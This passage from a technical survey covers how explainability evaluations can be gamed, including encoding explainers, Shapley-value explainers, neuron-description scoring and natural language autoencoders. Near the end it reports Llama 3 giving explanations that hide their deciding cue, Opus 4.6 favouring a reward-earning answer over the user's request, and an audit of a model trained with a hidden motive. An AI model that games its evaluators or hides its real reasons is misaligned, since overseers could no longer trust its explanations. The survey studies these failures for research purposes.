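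For Grad-CAM, a common way of highlighting image regions, the ranking on a set of small photographs was nearly reversed, with a correlation of 0.81 on a scale where −1 is the correct order and 1 is the reverse. ROAR, which retrains the classifier on the masked images, did worse, at 0.99. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to information leaking through the shape of the masks, and possibly to retraining that failed to converge.

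F-Fidelity, their own test, fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share. It then removes a random portion of the highlighted features, never more than that share. The copy has therefore been trained on gaps of this size, and those gaps carried no information about the label. F-Fidelity scored −0.60 on the Grad-CAM ranking that the other tests got backwards, and a perfect −1 in three other comparisons with the same type of network.

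Fine-tuning of this kind rewards correct answers on masked inputs, so it would probably also undo the wrapper's rule. But the test then measures the fine-tuned copy, which may not behave like the original model. Hsia and colleagues had already made this objection to retraining. Zheng and colleagues also tested explanations they had degraded with noise, not explanations optimised to score well.

*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) use a gentler mask, in "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the soft versions set a random part of that list to zero instead of deleting the word. That part is larger for words the explanation rates as important when measuring comprehensiveness, and for unimportant words when measuring sufficiency. The result is closer to real text, but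 ordinary inputs don't contain partly erased words, so a detector could presumably learn to recognise them.

Masks can also carry information when nobody is trying to game a score. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) masked inputs to simple logic tasks according to their saliency scores, then retrained networks on the masked data. The networks were considerably more accurate than the unmasked values alone allowed, so the pattern of masks must have provided additional information.

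### Encodings that pass EVAL-X

EVAL-X avoids this leak because its evaluator trains on randomly masked inputs, but Hsia and colleagues found two ways to encode a prediction that the evaluator accepts.

They first counted how much more often each word appears in positive reviews than in negative ones, and vice versa. For each new review, they took the classifier's prediction and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label, using nothing else about the classifier. With ten highlighted words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, and with 100 words 92.4%, nearly the same as the classifier's 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than ten points as a sign of encoding, so ten words were enough to pass, but a single word, at 61.5%, was not.

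Their other method searches the review for a word that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label. With access to EVAL-X, the method needs only one word for EVAL-X to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and used their votes to choose the words. These explanations passed the accuracy test once they contained 50 words.

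Random masks don't stop either method, because they only break the link between the label and the pattern of visible words. The cat-and-dog selector needed that link because the pixels it selected showed only background. The encodings for EVAL-X use real associations between words and labels, which the evaluator is supposed to learn.

In an example adapted from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath's paper, the review is "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlight "terrible" because that word is generally a stronger sign of a negative review. EVAL-X correctly predicts "negative" from "terrible", but a reader would wrongly conclude that the prediction came from a word about the reviewer's day.

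In many reviews, the most typical words will also be the ones the classifier used, so some of these highlights will be right by chance. The highlights score well on EVAL-X whether or not the classifier used those words.

### Encoding as extra information

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath define encoding by asking what the choice of features reveals. Let S be the set of features that an explainer shows, x_S their values and y the label, and let E_S equal 1 when the explainer chooses S. The explanation encodes if, with some probability above zero, it shows features for which

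q(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ q(y | x_S)

This is almost the same comparison as the one in Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition of label leakage. The left side is for someone who knows that the explainer chose these features, and the right side is for someone who knows only their values. If the two sides are always equal, the explanation has no hidden content, a property the paper calls "what you see is what you get".

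Their main example uses three fair coins, a, b and c. When c is heads, the label copies a, and when c is tails, it copies b. The copy is correct 90% of the time. An explainer looks at c and shows whichever coin the label copied, but never shows c. Across all cases where a is heads, the label is heads 70% of the time, but this rises to 90% in the cases where the explainer chose to show a. The explanation encodes because the choice to show a reveals that c is heads.

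ROAR gives this explainer a perfect score because it rewards explanations that leave nothing predictive behind, and the two hidden coins carry no information about the label. The explainer also gets a perfect score on a test that deletes the chosen features instead of blanking them. The paper attributes this test to FRESH.

EVAL-X does better, but not always. If it scores explanations by the average log-probability of the label and explanations can be any size, the best-scoring explanation never encodes. But people usually want short explanations. With a limit of one coin, the encoding explainer gets the best possible score, −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing a and −0.69 for always showing c. In experiments, encoding explanations also matched the best possible score when EVAL-X used accuracy instead of log-probability. Hsia and colleagues used short explanations and accuracy, so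 their attack is consistent with the proof.

REAL-X, an explainer trained against the same kind of evaluator, had the same problem. Puli's team made each image from two animal photographs and a colour that determined which photograph supplied the label. When REAL-X could show only one quarter of an image, it always showed the photograph that supplied the label and never the colour.

### A penalty for encoding

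The paper's remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_S ; y | x_S)

Here I is the mutual information between the explainer's choice and the label given the values, averaged over explanations. It is zero only when the explanation does not encode. In the coin example it is about 0.10. With α = 20, the value used throughout the experiments, the encoding explainer's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5, while the explainer that always shows c still scores −0.69.

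When a label has two equally likely values, blind guessing scores −0.69. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score lower, so a lower score is evidence of encoding. On the animal images, the explanation that hid the colour scored −0.41 with EVAL-X and −0.87 with STRIPE-X. An explainer that always showed the bottom-right quarter scored −0.61 with both.

That order is debatable. The fixed explainer shows the wrong photograph half the time, while the encoding one always shows the right photograph but leaves out the reason for choosing it. STRIPE-X gives more weight to the absence of hidden information than to relevance. A user who already knew about the colour rule might prefer the encoding explanation.

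The guarantee also has a gap. For any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some α puts them in the right order, but the α needed depends on how strongly the first one encodes. An explainer that encodes only slightly could therefore escape a fixed penalty. In practice, trained networks estimate both terms, and those networks make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty evaluator predicts one label whenever it sees a certain noise feature and the other label whenever it sees another. A selector could get a perfect EVAL-X score by showing whichever noise feature produces the right label. The paper suggests training explainers on STRIPE-X directly, but this would tend to produce explainers that exploit such errors.

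### A language model that left out the deciding sentence

STRIPE-X can also test explanations from a model not trained on a masking score. Puli's team generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. In a second sentence, the reviewer either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The team asked Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, for the sentiment about the film and the words that led to its answer.

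For a review that called the day resplendent and the film hollow, Llama 3 gave "hollow" as its explanation. When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, the model gave "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases, it named the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score, calculated on the five most common selections, was −2.78, far below −0.69.

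Puli's abstract describes this as encoding even though the model was prompted for explanations without it. That request was unclear, because the prompt instructed Llama 3 both to select as few words as possible and to include all the words it had looked at. Naming only "hollow" follows the first instruction and breaks the second, so the result may partly reflect how the model resolved the conflict.

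Asking only for completeness would create the opposite problem, since a model could repeat the whole review. That explanation would not encode, and it would get the best possible EVAL-X score. The inserted-word test has the same weakness if it doesn't penalise needless mentions. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* proves that a model can get a perfect score on that version of the test by answering at random and repeating its entire input as the explanation.

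## Attribution models trained on masked inputs

An attribution model gives every feature a number, such as +0.25 for a word that pushed the target model towards "positive", whereas a feature selector makes a yes-or-no choice about each feature. Computing these numbers accurately can take more than 100,000 masked runs of the target model for one image. As with feature selectors, a network trained in advance can replace those runs with a single pass, an approach called amortization.

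An attribution model's training objective affects how easily it can score well without giving faithful attributions. Researchers can reward the model for masks that change the target model's output, or train it to approximate an exactly defined quantity.

### Masks that can fool the classifier

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network that takes an image and a class and returns a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the edited image keeps the original pixel, and where it is 0, a filler replaces it. The network minimises

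λ₁ × roughness(M) + λ₂ × size(M) − log f(kept region) + λ₃ × f(image without that region)^λ₄

Here f is the classifier's probability for the chosen class, and the λ values are fixed weights. The first two terms keep the mask smooth and small. The last two reward preservation and deletion, which resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

The classifier stays fixed, so the network can't train it to read a code. But the network controls the classifier's input, and classifiers are easy to fool. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely alters a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. The filler can also add evidence, as when a green patch suggests grass and makes "giraffe" more likely.

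Dabkowski and Gal made such tricks harder by varying the filler during training. Half the time it was a heavily blurred copy of the image, and otherwise a random colour with noise. The network also produced its masks at a quarter of the image's resolution, which limits fine patterns. They concede that the network could still learn adversarial masks in theory, but think this is difficult in practice because the same network has to produce masks for every image.

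When the network was always given the correct class during training, it learned another shortcut, which was to mark the most prominent object regardless of class. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by giving it a false class 30% of the time and penalising any mask it produced in those cases.

The finished network could process more than 100 images a second. With the GoogLeNet classifier, a box drawn around its mask missed the labelled object in 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for masks optimised one image at a time. This is a questionable test of faithfulness. Dabkowski and Gal themselves describe a classifier that might recognise polar bears by the snow around them. A faithful mask would then mark the snow, which would count as an error on this test.

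### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the profit of a joint venture among its members in 1953. In explainability research, the members are features and the profit is the target model's output. A value function v(S) gives that output when only the features in S are available. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = average over all orderings of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S contains the features that come before i in the ordering. The values always add up to the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none. A feature that never changes the output gets zero.

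Suppose a classifier reads the two-word review "not bad". Its confidence that the review is positive is 0.5 with no words, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.7 with both. Adding "not" first changes the confidence by −0.1, and adding it after "bad" changes it by +0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.25. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and +0.3, which average −0.05. The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the confidence with both words and with none.

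A two-word input has only four subsets, but an image divided into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP does this by sampling subsets and solving a separate fitting problem for every input.

Several of the researchers behind REAL-X turned that fitting problem into a training loss. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained an explainer to minimise

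average of ( v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φᵢ for i in S )²

The average runs over inputs, classes and random subsets S. With d features, the probability of drawing S is proportional to 1 / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. This excludes the empty and full sets and makes very small and very large subsets more likely. The explainer's numbers must also add up to v(all) − v(∅). If they don't, FastSHAP adds an equal share of the difference to each feature's number.

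For "not bad", the only subsets left are the two single words, with equal weight:

½ × [ (−0.1 − φ_not)² + (−0.4 − φ_bad)² ], with φ_not + φ_bad = 0.2

The loss is lowest, at 0.1225, when the explainer outputs the Shapley values, +0.25 and −0.05. An explainer that exaggerated the contrast to +0.5 and −0.3 would still satisfy the constraint, but its loss would be 0.185. Jethani and colleagues proved that, in general, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the explainer with the lowest loss outputs exact Shapley values, even though its training data includes none.

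Without the constraint, the explainer could reduce the loss to zero by answering −0.1 and −0.4, which makes both words look negative in a positive review. With more features the error should be smaller, because large subsets also move the total towards the correct value. But FastSHAP leaves out the correction in its image experiments, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those results.

### What more training can and cannot fix

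FastSHAP is harder to game than a mask the explainer chooses freely, because it hides randomly sampled parts of the input. The explainer therefore can't learn to produce an edited image that fools the classifier. It also can't rely on a code, because no second network is trained to decode its output. It can lower the loss only by producing numbers whose sums match v more closely.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, proved a limit on the remaining error:

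average distance from the exact Shapley values ≤ √( 2H × (L − L*) )

L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would get, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). H is 1 for two features and only about 5.9 for 196 patches. For the exaggerated explanation of "not bad", L − L* is 0.0625, so the limit on its distance from the exact Shapley values is about 0.35, which is also the actual distance. Further optimisation brings the explainer closer to the exact Shapley values, whereas under Goodhart's law it would move the explainer further away.

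In practice nobody knows L*, so a high loss may mean either that the explainer is poor or that the target model's features interact. In the two-word example, L* was 0.1225 because "not" reverses the effect of "bad", which no pair of separate scores can fully express. As a related check on whether Shapley values are trustworthy, *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes trying to train a purely additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, to the same accuracy as the original model.

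The proof also takes the value function as given. Most models need a complete input, so someone has to define v(S) when features are missing. By default, FastSHAP uses a surrogate, a network trained to reproduce the target model's output on the full input from a randomly masked copy. This avoids running the target model on strange inputs, but it can change the explanation. If "bad" often appeared after "not" in the training reviews, the surrogate might give a confidence of 0.3 for "bad" alone. The exact Shapley values would then be +0.15 and +0.05, and "bad" would count in the review's favour.

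An ideal surrogate also gives credit for information that the target model never used. Like the L2X and INVASE objectives, it can't distinguish between a feature the model uses and another that always matches it, so the two split the credit equally. A lender's model that used income but ignored postcode could seem to rely on postcode if the two were closely correlated. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that their default reflects the information in each feature, not the model's algebraic dependence on it. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know what the model used, and longer training would not remove it.

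### Speed and accuracy

On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. The fastest alternative needed 200 to 500 runs. The speedup was larger on images. FastSHAP explained 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, in about 2.4 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took 18 hours. Training FastSHAP took about two and a half hours, so it would save time overall after roughly 135 images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it would do so after about 1,500.

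Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute for images, so Jethani and colleagues compared the methods with masking tests, scored by an evaluator like EVAL-X. They first removed the most important regions first and measured average accuracy, where lower is better. On Imagenette, FastSHAP scored 0.51, Grad-CAM 0.52, and Kernel SHAP with the same surrogate 0.61. When they instead added the most important regions first, Kernel SHAP with the surrogate scored 0.82, better than FastSHAP's 0.79.

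Covert, Kim and Lee adapted the method to vision transformers, which process an image as 196 patches and can be made to ignore some of them. Their explainer, ViT Shapley, was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP run with 120,000 model evaluations. On bone X-rays, deleting patches in the order of importance ViT Shapley assigned reduced the average probability of the correct class to 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the best competing method and 0.85 for random deletion.

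That test uses the same surrogate as the training loss, which favours ViT Shapley. But ViT Shapley also performed best on Imagenette when a separately trained network scored the explanations. It did worse than several methods on ROAR, probably because the positions of the deleted patches revealed the class. After the researchers removed position information from ROAR's retrained classifier, ViT Shapley performed best again, at least when few patches were missing.

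Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Amortization* that an explainer can also learn from inaccurate Shapley estimates that take little compute. If the right answer is 0.25 and the estimates average 0.25, a network that minimises squared error learns 0.25, and the noise only slows training. But if every estimate is 0.1 too high, the network learns 0.35, and more data doesn't correct the error.

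The explainer learned from Kernel SHAP estimates made with only 512 samples per image. Its outputs were much more accurate than those estimates, and roughly as accurate as estimates made with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Training on an estimator with a known bias gave poor results, as the theory predicted. FastSHAP was about as accurate for the same amount of computation, so the main advantage of this simpler method is that it works with any unbiased estimate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a similar method for text, training a BERT language model to predict importance scores that a slower Shapley estimator has already calculated.

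### From classifiers to language models

Since 2025, researchers have extended amortized attribution. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the least-squares loss to an agent's actions and expected rewards, and again proves that exact Shapley values are the unique minimum. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains an explainer for neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) works on the value function instead, using a pretrained model for tables to estimate outputs when features are missing.

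*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, an explainer that estimates how much each earlier piece of text influenced a sentence generated by a language model. AT2 uses the attention weights the model already calculates, which govern how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) draws on earlier ones. It combines the weights from all the model's attention heads, with one learned coefficient per head. To train AT2, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, removing a random half of the tokens each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that AT2's predictions correlated with the changes in the model's output.

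AT2 performed about as well as methods that need at least 32 new model runs for every explanation, and took less than half the time of one run. Simply averaging the attention weights worked badly on one of the models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to find which of a reasoning model's thoughts influenced its final answer. AT2 has so few parameters that it probably has little room to learn elaborate tricks. But it learns from how the model behaves on text with half its tokens missing, which is far from normal text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention weights in the same way to predict which image regions influence a model's reasoning.

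*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) describes ViaSHAP, a network that is both the target model and its own explainer. It outputs a score for each feature and adds the scores to make its prediction. One part of the loss rewards correct predictions, and the other is FastSHAP's loss with the network itself supplying v. On 25 tabular datasets, the best versions predicted about as well as leading tree-based methods. Their Shapley estimates were also more accurate than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained on the same network.

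The known minimum is a weaker safeguard here because v changes during training. The network can reduce the FastSHAP part of the loss to zero by becoming purely additive, so that its features no longer interact. The explanation would then be accurate, but only because training had simplified the model. The good predictive results suggest that this did little harm on those datasets. Researchers still can't use ViaSHAP to explain an existing model, because they would have to replace that model.

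### Eight versions of the same value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used FastSHAP's type of loss to compare eight value functions. Some replaced missing features with zeros or averages, and others drew replacements from real records or from edited cases with a different prediction. The explainer learned some better than others. Its most important feature matched that of a long Kernel SHAP run 90% of the time when zeros replaced missing features, but only 53% of the time when the replacements came from edited cases.

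The team then showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight versions reliably improved their decisions. With three of them, the odds that a reviewer reported greater confidence were 49% to 58% higher than with no explanation. The version with zeros had the best deletion score, but reviewers were especially likely to call it confusing. These results show that training on reviewers' confidence or sense of clarity could favour a different explanation from training on deletion, though they don't establish which version was most faithful.

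### Evidence against the prediction goes missing

Even exact Shapley values can mislead when people see only the highest ones. FastSHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are class-dependent, meaning they score features for or against one chosen class. The top features are those that support that class, so people don't see the evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* gives the example of a hospital discharge summary that implies a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from "pt denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

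The paper proves that explanations for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than the full input does. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. Explaining the true label is worse, because the choice of features can then reveal information about the label that wasn't in the model's prediction. On three clinical datasets, the top features from many class-dependent methods predicted the true label better than the full input did.

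Errors in the network that scored the partial inputs could also have caused this. The researchers therefore ran the same test with methods that provably can't beat the full input on average. Those methods still exceeded it slightly on two datasets, which roughly indicates the size of the scoring error. The class-dependent methods exceeded it by more, so leakage is the likelier explanation for most of the gap.

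Their remedy, FastSHAP-KL, keeps the loss and changes the value function:

v(S) = −KL( probabilities from the full input ‖ probabilities from S )

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. A feature now scores well if it brings the probabilities across all classes closer to the prediction on the full input, whichever class the feature supports. In the discharge summary, "denies" would score well for bringing 80% back down to 55%. A slower version, SHAP-KL, solves the problem separately for each input.

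The new value function can also hide evidence. Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk when given neither of two entries in a patient's notes, 90% when given only the first, 10% when given only the second, and 50% when given both. Ordinary Shapley values for "high risk" would be +0.4 and −0.4. Showing only the top entry would suggest a risk of 90%, but a doctor shown both values would see that the entries conflict. Under the KL version, both entries score zero, because the model's prediction is the same with both entries visible as with both masked.

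The experimental results were mixed. The researchers scored each method by how well its top features predicted the true label, averaged over different numbers of features, with higher scores being better. Class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. FastSHAP-KL clearly beat FastSHAP on retinal images (−1.40 against −1.85). REAL-X, which also considers all classes, narrowly led on heart recordings. On discharge summaries, LIME and a class-dependent version of SHAP tied for first at −0.614, and FastSHAP-KL scored −0.634. The paper still recommends class-dependent methods when the question is about the same class for every input, such as which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing.

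## Neuron and activation descriptions scored by a second model

Attribution models explain an output by scoring parts of the input, while other explainers describe parts of the network in words. Many describe individual neurons. A neuron produces one number, its activation, for every token the network reads. A researcher who sees high activations on "due", "expires" and "by Friday" might call the neuron a deadline detector.

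People can write a description of almost any neuron, and it will usually sound convincing. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tested such descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by having a second model make predictions from them.

### The simulation score

GPT-4 first read excerpts of text on which a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, had been especially active. Each token came with its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the pattern. A simulator, also GPT-4, then read the description and the bare text of some excerpts, and predicted the activation on every token from 0 to 10. If it gave "8" and "10" equal probability, its prediction counted as 9. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

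r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron reads "Essays are due on Friday", and the simulator tries two descriptions of it:

| | Essays | are | due | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
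| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Predicted from "words about deadlines" | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The real activations and the predictions from "words about deadlines" both average 3. In each set, the squared deviations from that average add up to 56, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 51, so the description scores 51/56, or 0.91. "Days of the week" gets Friday right but misses "due", and scores 30/√(56 × 80), or 0.45. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so halving every prediction would change neither score.

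GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons this way. The OpenAI team reported that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Human descriptions were still better than GPT-4's. The team could raise scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its description using the neuron's responses to them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a similar loop for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, splitting the description into separate parts before refining them.

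### Training an explainer on its best descriptions

Bills and colleagues only prompted GPT-4, whereas Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained explainers on the score in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Their explainers described MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 of them.

For each neuron, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions, each based on a different selection of 10 to 20 excerpts with the most active tokens marked. A simulator scored each description on new excerpts, 20 that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The researchers kept the highest-scoring description for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce these descriptions directly. They used the score only to choose which descriptions the explainer would imitate, so training optimized the explainer for the score less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

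In one example of this selection, a neuron's excerpts included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report and passages in Russian and Italian. The candidate description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" sounds reasonable but scored 0.01. The selected description, which scored 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A rater skimming the excerpts might well have preferred the first description.

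Scoring dozens of candidate descriptions per neuron with a large prompted model would have been too expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a simulator. It outputs the activation for every token directly, without long instructions or examples in the prompt. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to find the best descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those. Describing and scoring cost about $0.046 per neuron.

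The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match 50 attempts by the fine-tuned version. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on the fine-tuned model's descriptions, and it scored slightly higher than that model.

On 100 neurons, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini explainer averaged 0.61 and a human expert averaged 0.55, but the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert made about three. The expert, one of the paper's authors, had scored highest among four people who tried the task, and could revise each description after seeing its score.

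Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator could learn to link descriptions to activations through patterns that mean nothing to a person, and then favour descriptions containing those patterns. They therefore scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model without this fine-tuning. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the explainer and 0.34 for the expert, but the explainer's lead was still about 12% of the expert's score, compared with 11% before. Such patterns are therefore unlikely to account for much of the lead. But the explainer beat the expert on 65 of the 100 neurons, down from 75.

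### Why a high score can hide errors

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of GPT-4's most successful descriptions, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fit the description, and other sentences on which the neuron had an activation above zero.

The neurons fired on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the words they fired on fit those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 descriptions, a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate description (the correlation was −0.1).

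The high scores came from an easy test. Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them well. It would lose points only if "2001" appeared in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%.

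Descriptions that are too broad can therefore score too well. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers all those cases and many in which the feature is inactive. Choi and colleagues' test, which uses 20 strong excerpts and five random ones, has the same weakness. They found in pilot work that steering a model with its neurons requires more precise descriptions.

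Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, propose two tests that need less compute and include more text on which the feature is inactive. In detection, a model uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Using both tests can expose a description that names the right words but not the contexts in which they matter, since such a description can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

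### What a neuron does with its information

A second weakness, which better sampling would not fix, is that the simulation score only measures when a neuron fires. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the network capitalize the next word, or it might be counting sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affect the model's output by copying activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, giving them the values they had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons by how well a matching description had scored.

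On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. It beat random choice only on numbers, where it still did far worse than a baseline that ignored the descriptions and picked neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test sentences. That baseline also relied on correlation, so correlation can identify neurons that matter when it is measured on the relevant inputs. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, and Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons may be the wrong thing to describe.

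Many researchers now describe features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector (the list of numbers at one layer for one token) as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. These features tend to have clearer meanings than neurons, but a description can still miss what they do.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates on text about business competition. Turning the feature up makes the model write about war. The two facts together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature represents phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

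The steering test turns up one feature while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think", then repeats this with two other features chosen at random. A judge model reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. For comparison, an input test has a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, then checks whether the first five produce higher activations on average.

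Descriptions written from activating text did better on the input test, while those written from the words that a feature makes more or less likely did better on the steering test, by margins that reached 15% to 30%. Methods that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best. Choi and colleagues' descriptions scored highest on the input test but did worse than the output-based ones on steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute the high input score to optimisation for describing what activates a neuron. Their comparison doesn't show that this optimisation made the descriptions worse at predicting effects, but the simulation score didn't reward better predictions of them.

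Paulo and colleagues' intervention score also measures effects. A scorer model reads text x′ written while the feature is turned up, and text x written normally, and the score is the average of

log p(description | x′) − log p(description | x)

A good description should be more probable after the scorer has read the altered text. Paulo and colleagues recommend comparing interventions only at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model produce much the same words whatever the prompt, and those words are easy to describe. A pipeline that could set its own intervention strength could easily raise this score by increasing that strength. Neither team trained an explainer on its effect score. Other researchers have trained models to describe their own features, as a later section explains.

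### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A single feature captures only part of what a model represents at a given moment. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe a whole activation vector, and tested the descriptions by reconstructing the vector from them. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

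A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model, which stays fixed. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and outputs an estimate of the vector. Training minimises the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original vector h and the reconstruction ĥ.

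At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the ones that lead to smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to do better with the descriptions it receives. The researchers report results as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean vector)

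An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on text in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of a passage. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style.

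Descriptions also became more informative on five tasks with known answers, though some gains were small. On one classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tasks are better for tracking training progress than for showing that the method is needed.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identified something that affected the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, producing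 endings like "a ferocious mouse".

That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more effectively than adding a random vector did. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

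The method has also helped in investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began to reply. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a separate test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. A different test, covered later, found no benefit from activation-reading tools.

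### True themes and false details

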